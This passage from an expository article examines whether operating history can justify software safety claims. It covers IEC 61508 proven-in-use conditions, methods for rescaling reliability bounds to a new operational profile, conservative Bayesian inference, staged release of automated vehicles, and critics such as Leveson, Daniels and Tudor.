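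Under these rules, the sensor would have failed the first check because its chips had changed. The rules would also have exposed the exceptions. IEC counts data generated by the hardware, such as diagnostics, as input, so the supplier would have had to compare how often and in what sequences exceptions arose in the old plants and the new one.

The supplier would have needed more than the usual records to make that comparison. The 61508 Association's minimum list includes device hours, firmware versions, evidence of the manufacturer's quality management, and failure data that separates dangerous failures from safe ones. The sensor company could have supplied most of that and still missed the problem. It would also have needed a history of temperature, humidity and corrosive substances, the number of exceptions in each group, the time since the last restart, the chip version in each unit, and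 independent evidence that the logger was working.

Analysts have to prepare even a complete log before comparing it with future use. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that every clock time is unique, so a log of actual times could never match a later one. Analysts have to convert the entries to relative times, such as seconds since start-up. IEC warns that proof may still be difficult when the inputs are a clock signal or analogue data, which would include temperature.

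IEC (2026) lists the stricter conditions among the changes in the third edition of the main standard's software part, with additions to cover the two higher levels. Voting closed on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition also revises the annex on proven in use, adding explanations and examples, and clarifies how the standard's scope covers artificial intelligence. If the same conditions apply to an AI component that accepts free text or camera images, its supplier could hardly document every combination of inputs.

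### What an exact match would rule out

The book chapter that rejects any relaxation concedes that the conditions on versions and profiles make the guidance "all but inapplicable" to most software. Ladkin and Littlewood give an example that seems to confirm this, in which a client wants to use an operating system that has run for 100 million hours without failing at a particular safety function. If everything from start-up to shut-down counts as one demand, as Ladkin suggests for operating systems, no demand is likely to occur twice. They conclude that future use would have to consist of exactly the sequences in the log, and they can't see how anyone could demonstrate that.

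The calculation requires only that future demands come from the same distribution as past ones, not that they repeat them. IEC's 2016 rule, under which each combination must already have occurred, is therefore stricter than the mathematics requires. The 5,000 simulated accidents at Sizewell B count as evidence even if none of them ever happens at the real plant, as long as real accidents come from the population that the testers sampled. In practice, though, a log in which every entry is unique is little help in checking whether two customers draw from the same population. No finite log can prove that two distributions are exactly equal, and statistical tests can only limit how different they are likely to be.

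A rule this strict would exclude useful evidence. Ladkin says that many companies have old equipment with an excellent record, but built it when the standard's documentation requirements were looser. In his talk he asks the audience to imagine a lift in a mine shaft. In one version, an engineer explains that the safety software has run for fifteen years and never failed. In the other, the engineer explains that the old software never failed either but lacked the right documents, so the company rewrote it with perfect documentation, and this is the new software's first trip.

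Most people would probably choose the old software, even though fifteen years is not enough for the lowest integrity level. One copy running continuously would have accumulated about 131,000 hours, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 2.3 failures per 100,000 hours, more than twice the limit for that level. An assessor who rejected the record for that reason would discard the only operating evidence anyone had. But the example doesn't support accepting records from loosely similar use, because the fifteen years seem to come from the same equipment doing the same job.

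Strict conditions can also penalise careful suppliers. In a continuation of the sensor story, the company corrects the fault and collects half a million failure-free hours in plants like the new one. Another customer with a similar plant needs level 2, which requires three million hours, so the company asks the customer to wait two or three years. A competitor has much poorer logs but followed the prescribed development methods, so its assessor correctly applies the standard and approves the product for level 2 at once. Suppliers have little reason to keep good records when the rule for using them is demanding and documentation offers an easier route.

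Ladkin suggests that the company could learn more from the same hours of operation by modelling its software as a Markov chain. It would estimate the probability of each step from the logs and calculate the chance of reaching a dangerous failure. He leaves open whether this would justify the sale. But a failure-free log contains no steps into failure, so the chain would include only paths that had not led to failure.

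Another approach keeps the strict condition but asks less of the record. The book chapter summarises work by Littlewood and John Rushby on systems with two channels. One channel does the normal work and may be complex. The other is so simple that it may contain no faults at all, and its only job is to bring the system to a safe state if the complex channel fails dangerously. If P_A is the assessor's probability that the complex channel fails on a demand, P_B the probability that the simple one is imperfect, and C the probability that something defeats both together, then the system's pfd is at most

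C + (1 − C) · P_A · P_B

With C at 10^-5 and the other two at 10^-3, the result is about 1.1 × 10^-5. The complex channel only has to support a claim of one failure in 1,000, so it requires about 3,000 demands instead of 300,000. Its profile can also differ from past use by something under one demand in 1,000, instead of one in 100,000. But the value of C is a judgement, and it makes up most of the total.

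IEC's original wording dealt with small differences by requiring analysis and testing wherever the new use departed from the old. That could have worked well for the sensor. If the faulty unit failed at random about every two weeks, a six-week trial in the new plant's conditions would have had about a 95% chance of exposing the fault. The company in the story examined the difference it knew about by checking whether the new chips followed the old instructions. It didn't examine how the chips would respond to the hot, corrosive air, or what the software would do without a restart after each hot spell.

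## The case for correcting the record when the profile changes

Under IEC's 2016 conditions, the airport shop could not use the town shop's record, because foreign payments are thirty times as common at the airport. But the town shop did take some foreign payments, and the airport will receive the same three kinds of payment in different proportions. Several researchers, many of them at City University in London, have worked out what claims such a record can still support. If an assessor can say how the two profiles differ, the old record can support a weaker claim, and the assessor can calculate how much weaker.

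### A bound for a different profile

Bishop and Povyakalo start from a record without failures, in which demands of class i occurred n_i times. The failure probability q_i within each class is unknown. For any set of values q_i, the chance of seeing no failures is the product of (1 − q_i)^(n_i) over all classes. As with the ordinary confidence bound, the assessor rules out every set that makes this chance smaller than α. Among the remaining sets, the assessor looks for the one with the highest pfd under the new profile, Σ p_i · q_i.

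The search is easier after replacing 1 − q with e^(−q), which is never smaller, so any error is on the safe side. Taking logarithms then turns the condition for staying in the running into

Σ n_i · q_i ≤ ln(1/α)

This works like a budget. At 95% confidence, the assessor has about 3.0 to spend on making the software look bad. Raising q_i by some amount costs n_i times that amount and adds p_i times it to the pfd. Each unit of budget therefore adds p_i/n_i to the pfd if it goes to class i. The worst case is to spend everything on the class where that ratio is highest, which gives

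bound = max(p_i/n_i) · ln(1/α)

The class with the fewest tests relative to its future share of use determines the bound. If the past and future profiles match, the ratio of future share to tests is 1/N for every class, and the formula reduces to the ordinary ln(1/α)/N.

A failure probability can't exceed 1, so a class with very few tests can't use up the whole budget, and the formula then gives a higher value than necessary. Three tests in the worst class are enough to avoid this at 95% confidence, and five at 99%.

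Suppose the town shop's 1,000 clean payments consisted of 890 ordinary payments, 100 refunds and 10 foreign payments. Dividing the airport's share of each type by these counts gives 0.60/890, 0.10/100 and 0.30/10. The last ratio is by far the largest, and it gives a 95% bound of 0.03 × 3.0, or 0.09. Unlike the uncorrected bound, this is above the airport's true pfd, but it is six times that value, so it isn't very useful. Ten clean foreign payments are too few to rule out nine failures in every 100 payments at the airport.

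Bishop and Povyakalo call the ratio of the new bound to the old one the scale factor, S. It equals the largest ratio of any class's future share to its share of the tests, which is 30 for the two shops. Dividing the record's 1,000 payments by 30 gives 33 that are "relevant" to the airport. An assessor could find them by keeping all ten foreign payments, plus three refunds and 20 ordinary payments to match the airport's mix, and discarding the rest. In 1992, Miller and colleagues suggested discarding tests this way for a Bayesian calculation, but without a formal justification.

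### Five classes and six tests

In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, testers divide 3,000 tests among five classes in the proportions they expect in use, and see no failures. One-tenth of all demand then moves from class 5 to class 3.

| Class | Tests | Expected share of demand | Share after the shift | Future share ÷ share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 1 |
| 2 | 540 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 1 |
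| 3 | 6 | 0.002 | 0.102 | 51 |
| 4 | 720 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 1 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.8 |

Before the shift, the 95% bound is 0.001. Afterwards the formula gives 0.051, and an exact calculation gives 0.040. The exact bound is forty times as high as before, even though nine demands in ten are the same, because six tests now have to represent a tenth of all use. By the formula, the 3,000 tests give the same bound as about 59 tests drawn from the new profile.

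In 2013 Wolfgang Ehrenberger proposed a different formula for the same purpose, ln(1/α) · Σ p_i²/n_i. In effect, it divides ln(1/α) among the classes in proportion to their future use, which is one way failures could be distributed but not the worst case. After the shift it gives about 0.006, less than a sixth of the exact bound, so anyone who relied on it would greatly overstate the software's reliability.

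If testers think a class might gain an extra share Δp of demand, they can keep the bound unchanged by running N · Δp extra tests on it. Here, 300 more tests on class 3, a 10% increase in the total, would keep the bound at 0.001 if the tenth of demand moved there. These tests don't strengthen the claim for the expected profile.

If the assessor knows that some class's share may rise by 0.1, but not which one, the worst case is that class 1 gains it. Class 1 would then have a share of 0.178 with only 234 tests, which gives a bound of 0.0023. (Bishop and Povyakalo's table gives 0.0022, apparently a misprint, since their text says the bound increases by a factor of 2.3.) Running 300 extra tests on every class, or 1,500 in all, keeps the bound at 0.001 whichever class gains the 0.1.

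Preparing for doubt about how often rare classes occur takes fewer tests. If there are 50 such classes, giving each at least five tests adds at most 250 to the roughly 4,600 needed for a 99% bound of 0.001. The bound then holds as long as no rare class makes up more than about one in 900 demands.

An assessor who knows nothing about the future mix must assume that any one class could make up all of it. Each class then needs 3,000 tests for a 95% bound of 0.001. Five classes need 15,000 tests, which support a claim about every possible mix of the five.

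### What the correction takes for granted

The correction changes the shares p_i but assumes that the failure probability within each class stays the same. If yen and similar currencies made up 40% of the airport's foreign payments instead of 5%, the airport's pfd would be 0.12, above the corrected bound of 0.09.

An assessor who suspected this could put yen payments in their own class, but the town shop's ten foreign payments might include none in yen. Splitting a class never lowers the bound, because some part of the class always has at least as high a ratio of use to tests as the whole. Anyone who wants a low bound therefore has a reason to define classes broadly, but broad classes are the most likely to change in their internal mix.

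For a class with no tests, p_i/n_i is infinite and the formula gives no bound. The budget argument still gives one, though not a useful one. Assuming that the software always fails on an untested class uses none of the budget, so that class's whole share goes into the pfd. If class 3 had no tests instead of six, the bound would be 0.003 under the expected profile and about 0.103 after the shift.

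A kind of demand that nobody has listed doesn't appear in the sum, and the assessor has to estimate its share by other means.

Ladkin's temperature sensor is a harder test because more changed than the proportions of its use. The method also works when use is measured in hours, with the failure-free time in each condition replacing n_i. Suppose again that the old plants' half million hours included 500 hours of extreme conditions. The new plant has extreme conditions for four hours a day, a sixth of its time. The corrected 95% bound is (1/6)/500 × 3.0, or one failure in 1,000 hours, whereas the uncorrected bound was about one in 167,000.

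An assessor who made this correction would have seen that the record fell far short of supporting level 1, so the method would have led to the right decision. The corrected bound would still have been wrong, because the sensor fails about three times as often as the bound allows. The calculation treats all extreme hours as alike, so it doesn't account for the new chips or the missing restarts.

An assessor also can't make the correction unless the log shows which class each demand belonged to. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a good log for a monitor that decides whether an automated vehicle should abandon its planned manoeuvre. It labels each decision with the kind of road, the light, the weather, the speed band and the software version. A total of trips and failures lacks these labels.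 They also find that when a log omits the type of each failure, such as a false alarm or a missed hazard, the resulting claim can be dangerously optimistic even if the assessor tries to use the data cautiously.

### Counting how often code runs

Demand classes describe the world outside the program, and assessors may choose the wrong boundaries between them. An earlier paper, *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002), instead describes use by how often each segment of code runs. A segment is a series of instructions that always run together. Counters in the program can measure these rates both in tests and in service, so assessors don't have to guess which kinds of demand matter.

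He starts from a bound for software whose developers correct each fault when it first causes a failure. If a fault causes a failure with probability λ on each test, the chance that it survives T tests and then causes a failure on the next one is λ(1 − λ)^T. This chance is small for faults that cause frequent failures, because testing has almost certainly exposed them already, and for very rare ones, because they are unlikely to cause a failure on the next test. It is highest at about λ = 1/T, where it is just under 1/(e·T), with e ≈ 2.718. A program that started testing with F faults therefore has at most an F/(e·T) chance of failing on the next test. With 12 faults and 10,000 tests, this bound is about 0.00044.

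To carry this bound over to a new profile, Bishop assumes that each fault is in a single segment and causes failures in proportion to how often that segment runs. A fault in code that runs ten times as often in service as in testing will cause ten times as many failures. He doesn't know which segments contain the remaining faults, so he assumes that every line is equally likely to contain one. The scale factor is then an average over the segments, weighted by length. If segment j has a share L_j of the lines, runs r_j times per test and will run r'_j times per demand in service, the factor is

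S = Σ L_j · r'_j / r_j

His simplest example is a program with ten lines that always run, followed by a choice between two branches of ten lines each. Half the runs take each branch under the even profile, while 99% take branch 1 under the uneven profile.

| Segment | Runs per test, even profile | Runs per test, uneven profile | Ratio if tested evenly and used unevenly | Ratio if tested unevenly and used evenly |
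|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common code | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Branch 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 0.51 |
| Branch 2 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 50 |
| Scale factor (average) | | | 1 | 17.2 |

If testers use the even profile, the bound doesn't change in service, because the extra risk in the busier branch cancels the reduced risk in the other. Bishop calls this a "fair" test profile. For branches of unequal length, testers get one by dividing the runs in proportion to the amount of code each branch leads to. In a larger example, the left side of the first choice leads to 30 lines and the right side to 140, so 3 runs in 17 go left and 14 go right, and testers apply the same rule at each later choice. The scale factor is then 1 whether users always take the shortest path, always take the longest, or choose evenly at every branch.

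This approach is almost the opposite of Musa's advice to concentrate tests on the operations that customers use most. It is attractive because testers wouldn't need to know how customers will use the product.

But real programs rarely allow it. If users can make a loop repeat more often than it did in testing, the code inside will run more often and nothing elsewhere will compensate. When several parts of a program call the same subroutine, adjusting the runs in one part upsets the balance in the others. Choices may also depend on each other. For example, a variable can't exceed 10 in half the runs and 20 in 90% of them.

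Bishop therefore thinks giving up realistic testing would be a mistake. He recommends adding tests for the segments that run least, including separate tests of individual modules. Suppose the unevenly tested program had 1,000 tests, so that branch 2 ran only ten times. Running that branch by itself another 490 times would reduce the scale factor from 17.2 to about 0.84. If testers can work out the maximum frequency with which each segment could run, they can calculate a scale factor that covers every future profile. Bishop tried the method on two programs with known faults, and their failure rates after a change of profile stayed within the rescaled bounds.

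The factor is an average, so it can understate the effect on a particular program. If the only remaining fault in the example is in branch 2, the move to even use makes it cause failures 50 times as often, not 17 times. Bishop acknowledges this and says the average becomes more reliable as the number of faults grows. He also acknowledges that his assumption about running rates is questionable, since the values that reach a segment can change while the segment runs as often as before. In the payment program, the same conversion code might run once for every foreign payment, whether in euros or yen, so counting its runs wouldn't reveal a shift from one currency to the other.

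An untested demand class makes Bishop's bound useless, but a code segment that never ran in testing does not, because a short segment is unlikely to contain a fault if the program has only a few. This reasoning depends on a good estimate of F, the number of faults in the program.

An older proposal depends on such estimates even more. Wohlin (1995), in *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing*, considers systems such as telephone exchanges, where new services keep changing what users do. Testing everything again under each new profile would be very expensive. He suggests that before testing starts, developers estimate how many faults each service contains, for example from the overlap between the faults that separate code inspectors find. During testing they record where faults turn up, how long each service takes to run, and how often running a faulty part causes a failure.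 They can then simulate the new profile, with randomly generated users choosing services and sometimes meeting one of the faults estimated to remain.

In Wohlin's example, four services contain an estimated 15 faults. Testing finds and removes seven, and the software meets its requirement of 50 time units between failures. In a simulation of the new profile, the first failure comes after about ten time units and the second about one unit later, and none of the first six intervals between failures is longer than 30. The software would no longer meet the requirement, so the developers should test more before the usage changes. Wohlin says that only trying the method will show whether the simulated figures match what users experience.

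### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors often have other reasons to think a record carries over, such as thorough verification or evidence that the new conditions are milder. Names for such reasoning include "proven in use" and "globally at least equivalent", a French railway rule that a changed system must be at least as safe as the old one. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, treat these as versions of one argument, in which evidence from elsewhere supports a claim about a system in its present environment.

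Bayesian inference can combine such reasons with a test record, but it normally requires the assessor to state a probability for every possible value of the pfd, which few people could defend. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies. The calculation then uses the prior that gives the most pessimistic result among all those consistent with these beliefs.

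Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that the pfd is at most 0.0001, and needs it to be at most 0.001. The worst prior puts the 80% exactly at 0.0001. It puts the other 20% just above 0.001, where the software is unacceptable but as hard as possible to catch. The chance of 3,000 clean tests is about 0.74 in the good case and 0.05 in the bad one. Confidence in the software therefore rises to

0.8 × 0.74 / (0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.05) ≈ 0.98

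In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) call changes to the operational profile a major challenge for every argument from past use, and say that assessors can account for them conservatively in this kind of inference. One simple way is to count only the relevant tests. If the profile shifts as in the five-class example, 59 of the 3,000 tests remain and the assessor's confidence is only 0.81, barely above its starting value.

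### Moving to an environment thought no harder

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, study the belief that a new system is no worse than the one it replaces. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, note that the same reasoning applies when a system moves to a new environment. In the simplest case, the assessor knows the old pfd, p_A, and has confidence c that the new one is no higher. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

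1 − (1 − p_A) · c

If p_A is 0.0001 and c is 99%, this comes to 0.0101, about a hundred times the old pfd. Almost all of it is due to the other 1%, which is counted as certain failure because the assessor has given no reason to assume better.

A short trial in the new environment removes most of that doubt, because software that always fails would fail on the first demand. After 100 demands without a failure, the worst remaining case is a pfd of about 0.01, and the chance of failure on the next demand is at most about 0.00014. More experience in the old environment could not reduce the doubt in this example, because the assessor already knows the old pfd exactly.

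Littlewood and colleagues warn against using beliefs about the old pfd as the prior for the new one. They show that this is optimistic even when the new pfd is certainly no higher, because conditions that cause fewer failures also make bad software harder to detect. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that the old pfd is 0.0001 and a 10% chance that it is 0.1. If the same beliefs applied in the new environment, 1,000 demands without a failure would rule out 0.1 and leave an expected pfd of 0.0001. But in an easier environment, the bad software might have a pfd of only 0.001. It would then have better than a one-in-three chance of passing the same trial, and the expected pfd afterwards would be about 0.00014.

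*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to automated vehicles that move to new surroundings, where the failure rates before and after the move are both unknown. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao work through such a case in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026). A vehicle has driven in a city through the winter and will drive there in summer with the same software. A demand is one traffic scenario. Adverse scenarios make up 14% of demands in winter and 9% in summer, so the assessor is 90% confident that the vehicle is no more likely to fail in summer. The assessor is also 80% confident, for each season separately, that the failure probability is at most 0.0001. The target failure probability for summer is 0.001.

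They report that 1,000 clean winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, and that further winter driving adds less and less. Writing out an unfavourable prior that agrees with all of the assessor's statements shows why. The last column gives the chance of 1,000 clean winter scenarios followed by 200 clean summer ones.

| Prior probability | Failure probability in winter | Failure probability in summer | Chance of the clean record |
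|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | just over 0.001 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | just over 0.001 | just over 0.001 | 0.30 |

Multiplying the first column by the last and comparing the rows gives a confidence of 0.85 that the vehicle meets its summer target. Without the winter record, the worst case for 200 clean summer scenarios would be 0.83, so the winter record adds very little. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report a minimum of about 0.90 for the same evidence, but they omit their proof. Their figure appears to be too high, since this prior meets their stated conditions and gives only 0.85.

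The third row describes a vehicle that never fails in winter but is unacceptable in summer, so winter driving alone cannot rule it out. After 10,000 clean winter scenarios, the confidence that this prior allows drops to about 76%, below the assessor's initial 80%. This happens because such a record is more likely from a vehicle that never fails in winter than from one that fails once in 10,000 scenarios. Salako and Zhao find a similar effect in assessments of a single system, where good test results can eventually reduce confidence if the assessor's initial confidence was too low. The assessor of the vehicle needs either more summer driving or a good reason to think that the third row is impossible.

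The 90% is also a judgement. A lower share of adverse scenarios helps only if the vehicle fails in the scenarios that people classed as adverse. A vehicle that copes well with rain but badly with cyclists may perform worse in summer.

A conservative assessment gives the worst case only for a particular claim, set of beliefs and statistical model, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. The usual model assumes that demands are independent, and Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show that this assumption can make the result extremely optimistic. In the most extreme form of clustering they consider, the first test determines the outcome of all the others, so a thousand failure-free tests provide no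 more evidence than one.

### Staged release

An operator who controls how people use a system can also limit its use to what the record supports. Zhao and colleagues describe this for systems that lack enough evidence for full approval. The operator accepts the risk but keeps it small by restricting use, then relaxes the restrictions as confidence grows. Bishop and colleagues developed the idea for automated vehicles under the name "confidence bootstrapping". According to Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper, Bishop and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to calculate a minimum chance that the fleet will operate without failure over a limited period ahead. Safe operation during that period supports a better prediction for the next one.

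A simplified version shows how safe operation can justify wider use. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the vehicle's software has no dangerous faults, and has no firm beliefs about how likely it is to fail if it does have them. Before any driving, the worst case is a 10% chance of failure in the first stage, however short that stage is. Once the fleet has completed trips without failure, the worst case for the next stage depends only on the ratio of the number of trips in that stage to the number already completed.

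| Trips in the next stage, compared with all trips so far | Highest chance of any failure during that stage |
|---|---|
| The same number | 2.6% |
| Twice as many | 4.0% |
| Nine times as many | 7.1% |

An operator could start with 1,000 trips and then double the total ten times, reaching about a million. If all went well, the risk in each stage after the first would be at most 2.6%. The chance of any failure during the programme would still be at most 10%. The first stage has the highest risk per trip, which is a reason to run it at low speed or with a safety driver.

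These percentages apply only if the new trips are like the old ones. Doubling the number of trips on the same streets at the same hours comes close to that, but adding night driving or a new district doesn't. Bishop and Povyakalo's formula can set the pace here. The bound stays within a target as long as each class's share of use satisfies

p_i ≤ target · n_i / ln(1/α)

For a target of 0.001 at 95% confidence, six clean night trips would allow night driving to make up 0.2% of use, and 300 would allow 10%. After 3,000, all driving could be at night. The early trips in each class have to be made another way, such as through supervised driving. Correcting the software also complicates the plan, since the earlier trips tested a different version.

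A company that runs its own fleet can enforce these limits by refusing trips. The supplier of the payment program has no such control once it has sold a copy, because the shop's customers decide which currencies they pay in.

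## The case against inferring safety from operating history

Correcting a record and restricting a system's use both assume that past safe operation is evidence of future safety. Some safety engineers, including Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, reject that assumption for software, even when the old and new conditions look alike. Leveson argued the point with Ladkin in June 2013, in the mailing-list discussion where Graydon objected to reasoning by analogy.

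Matthew Squair, another member of the list, had doubted that successful hours of operation could justify a safety claim. Ladkin answered that the statistical argument had been accepted for decades and had helped to assess emergency systems in English nuclear power stations. Leveson replied that repeating an argument doesn't prove it, and that the lack of major accidents at British nuclear plants was only an anecdote. In her view, any change in the software, the hardware, the controlled system or the environment invalidates all earlier experience, unless engineers can prove, without statistics, that the change won't lead to an accident. She asked whether anyone knew of non-trivial software that had gone even a few years without changing.

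### Design errors do not wear out

Dewi Daniels and Nick Tudor, who both work for British software-safety companies, make the fullest version of the case in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Safety-Critical Systems Club, 2022). They say that statistics suit mechanical parts because engineers understand how corrosion, fatigue and uneven manufacture cause failures, and can build in safety margins. Software has none of these mechanisms. If a reliability engineer insists on a number for a program, Daniels and Tudor think the only honest answers are 1 and 0.

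Leveson goes further and doubts that software can fail at all. She compares it to a blueprint, which may not meet its requirements but doesn't break down, let alone "randomly".

Supporters of statistical assessment accept that software lacks the smooth behaviour that lets engineers extrapolate. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini say that software fails because of particular combinations of events, rather than too much of some identifiable stress.

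Daniels and Tudor illustrate the danger with a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs. The counter can't go above 65,535, so run 65,536 resets it to zero and produces a wrong output. After 65,535 correct runs, the formula for a failure-free record gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 22,000 runs, even though the next run is certain to fail.

Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that this misapplies the method. A Bernoulli process is a series of independent trials, like coin tosses, and runs that inherit a counter from earlier runs aren't independent. If the program cleared its memory before each run, the counter would never reach its limit.

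His reply is correct, but it limits the method to software that engineers can reset. Daniels and Tudor allow an exception of almost the same scope, for simple safety interlocks that keep no memory of earlier events. Reactor protection systems come close to fitting that description.

### A failure rate describes an environment too

Both sides accept that a program has no failure rate of its own, as the example of the two shops showed. The critics add that the environment can make software more likely to run into its faults, in ways that a simple failure rate does not show.

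Leveson cites NASA data from real aircraft in which software errors occurred in bursts, apparently when an aircraft flew close to a boundary in the program's logic, where programmers often make mistakes. She also cites Ravi Iyer's study of a widely used operating system, which found that software errors tended to come shortly before hardware failures. The hardware behaved strangely before it stopped, and this kept triggering the error-handling code until the code could no longer handle the errors.

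In both cases, one condition made many failures likely at once. A long period without failures could therefore mean only that the condition hadn't occurred, and the hours within that period wouldn't be independent evidence of safety.

Leveson's main example was Ariane 5, a European rocket that was lost while running software reused from Ariane 4. Ladkin answered that the case didn't count against the method, because the old and new distributions of inputs had nothing in common. Leveson replied that the two distributions differed at only one point in perhaps thousands.

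Ladkin and Leveson seem to have been counting different things. If a demand is a whole flight, and every Ariane 5 flight follows the new trajectory, one unfamiliar value in each flight makes all the demands new. Ladkin was therefore right that the statistics didn't support the reuse. But an engineer who compared the two rockets' inputs one by one would have found them almost identical, which is why Leveson distrusts judgements of similarity. Peter Bishop, who has worked on correcting records for a new profile, wrote in the discussion that showing two environments to be the same was "pretty tricky".

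### Conditions that nobody listed

Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that can't handle 29 February. It starts on 1 March 2016 and runs without failure through 28 February 2020. Those 35,040 hours are enough for a 95% upper bound on its failure rate of about one failure in 11,700 hours, but the program fails the next day.

Ladkin objects that the date is an input to this program, so every future date lies outside the observed profile and the record justifies no confidence about it. But many programs read a clock, and if each new date counted as a new kind of demand, no record of such a program would be useful. Ladkin suggests separating the part of the program that depends on the date and checking it by analysis. The assessor then uses knowledge of the design to decide which features of the date matter, and relies on statistics only for the rest of the program.

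This works only if somebody knows that the date is an input. Developers can be wrong about what the inputs are, as in the GPS jammer case. Ladkin describes a similar case, in which a ship's radar stopped working because one small component relied on GPS timing, which the radar's manufacturer did not know.

Daniels and Tudor add that software may respond to conditions that someone has hidden on purpose. Excel 97 contained a flight simulator that opened after an unlikely series of keystrokes. An attacker could plant harmful code that is triggered in the same way, perhaps after years of normal operation. Ladkin replies that the usual models already include such triggers if they occur at random in use. This does not apply when an attacker chooses the moment.

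Ladkin's general remedy is that developers of critical systems must know exactly what their software takes as input, and shouldn't include library code that nobody has analysed. Ladkin thereby concedes much of the critics' argument, because an operating record can't show which conditions matter for interpreting it. In Ladkin's temperature sensor, the condition that mattered was the number of error signals since the last restart, and nobody would have thought to record it until the sensor failed.

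### Reliable software can be unsafe

Software can do exactly what its specification requires and still contribute to an accident. In 1993 an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw after its software delayed the ground spoilers and reverse thrust, which slow the aircraft. The software was required to deploy them only when both main landing-gear legs registered weight. In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019, software followed its requirements when it pushed the nose down after a sensor failed. Daniels and Tudor say that in aviation accidents involving software, the requirements have usually been at fault.

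An assessor who counts only departures from the specification as failures will record all these flights as successes. Counting every dangerous outcome would solve that problem, but accidents depend on pilots, runways and weather as well as software, so a record of accidents applies to a new setting only if those are similar too.

Leveson is also concerned about code that hardly ever runs. A package may have run millions of times while its error-handling routines ran at most once or twice, and statistical testing may never reach them.

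Suppose software has a protective routine for an emergency that occurs once in 100,000 hours, and the software has run for three million hours without failure. That record supports a failure rate below one in a million hours at 95% confidence, which is the requirement for level 2. But the routine has run only about 30 times, so the record is also consistent with the routine failing nearly one time in ten. The claim for the whole system holds as long as emergencies remain that rare. In a plant where they happened every 1,000 hours, the system could fail a hundred times as often.

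### What the critics would rely on

Leveson prefers system safety engineering, in which engineers identify the hazards of the whole system and design controls for them. She points to MIL-STD-882, a US military standard that she says practitioners have used for 50 years and that has covered software since 1984. She thinks IEC 61508 lets managers do as little as possible and then tell a court that they followed an international standard. Bertrand Ricque, an engineer at the French company Sagem, largely agreed with her in the same discussion, but he thought industry would go on using IEC 61508 and that a few clear requirements would do more good than a rigorous text nobody applied.

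Daniels and Tudor would rely on the development process set out in DO-178C, the aviation software guidance, together with better requirements and formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that a program meets its specification. They report a 2018 trial at Warwick University in which three people checked automotive software containing 48 deliberate errors. One reviewed it by hand, another used a commercial checking tool, and the third used a formal tool made by Tudor's company, D-RisQ. All three found every planted error. The formal tool also found an unplanted one and cut the time by 60–80%. The trial is better evidence that formal methods save time than that they make software safer.

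Supporters of DO-178C say that in nearly 30 years, no airliner in passenger service has been lost because software developed under the guidance failed to meet its requirements. This argument also infers safety from operating history, though the history is of a development process instead of a single program. It holds only if future projects resemble past ones. It also leaves out accidents like those of the 737 MAX, where the requirements were wrong.

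### Why the statisticians disagree

In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood (2000) answers the argument about design errors with the usual reason for giving software a probability of failure on demand (pfd), which is that nobody knows when an input that triggers a fault will arrive. Software faults are usually called "systematic", but that word describes only how a fault causes a failure, not when the failure will happen.

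In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a reply to Littlewood on the mailing list, Tudor (2015) rejects this inference. He argues that software either works in its context of use or doesn't, and that a messy world doesn't make its execution random. He also complains that the opposing view costs industry and taxpayers money and holds back the British nuclear sector.

*Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software* (Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas, 2024) argues that a process can be fully determined and still unpredictable. Its example is a pseudo-random number generator, a program that always gives the same output from the same starting value, but whose output nobody can predict in practice without running it.

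Tudor and Littlewood agree on the facts. Both accept that a program behaves the same way whenever the circumstances are identical, and that nobody knows when the fatal circumstances will occur. That justifies using probabilities, but the simple formula also requires demands to be independent and their frequencies to stay the same, and Leveson's error bursts are evidence against both assumptions. Littlewood says in the same discussion that the simple models are plausible for many systems but clearly don't apply to all, and Ladkin told Leveson that the conditions make the method mostly impractical for real software. The two sides therefore differ little in practice. Ladkin and Littlewood want to keep the method with its conditions stated explicitly, while Tudor wants it removed from the standard or accompanied by a clear disclaimer.

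The statisticians' stronger argument is that the alternatives don't show how safe a system is. Society wants to know this, and Littlewood says that good engineers following the best practices still haven't answered the question. He points out in his 2000 paper that there is little data on how reliable software from any particular process turns out to be. Even good data would give only an average, and a new program might be worse than average. A proof may contain mistakes or rest on a wrong specification, in which case it gives no information about the failure rate.

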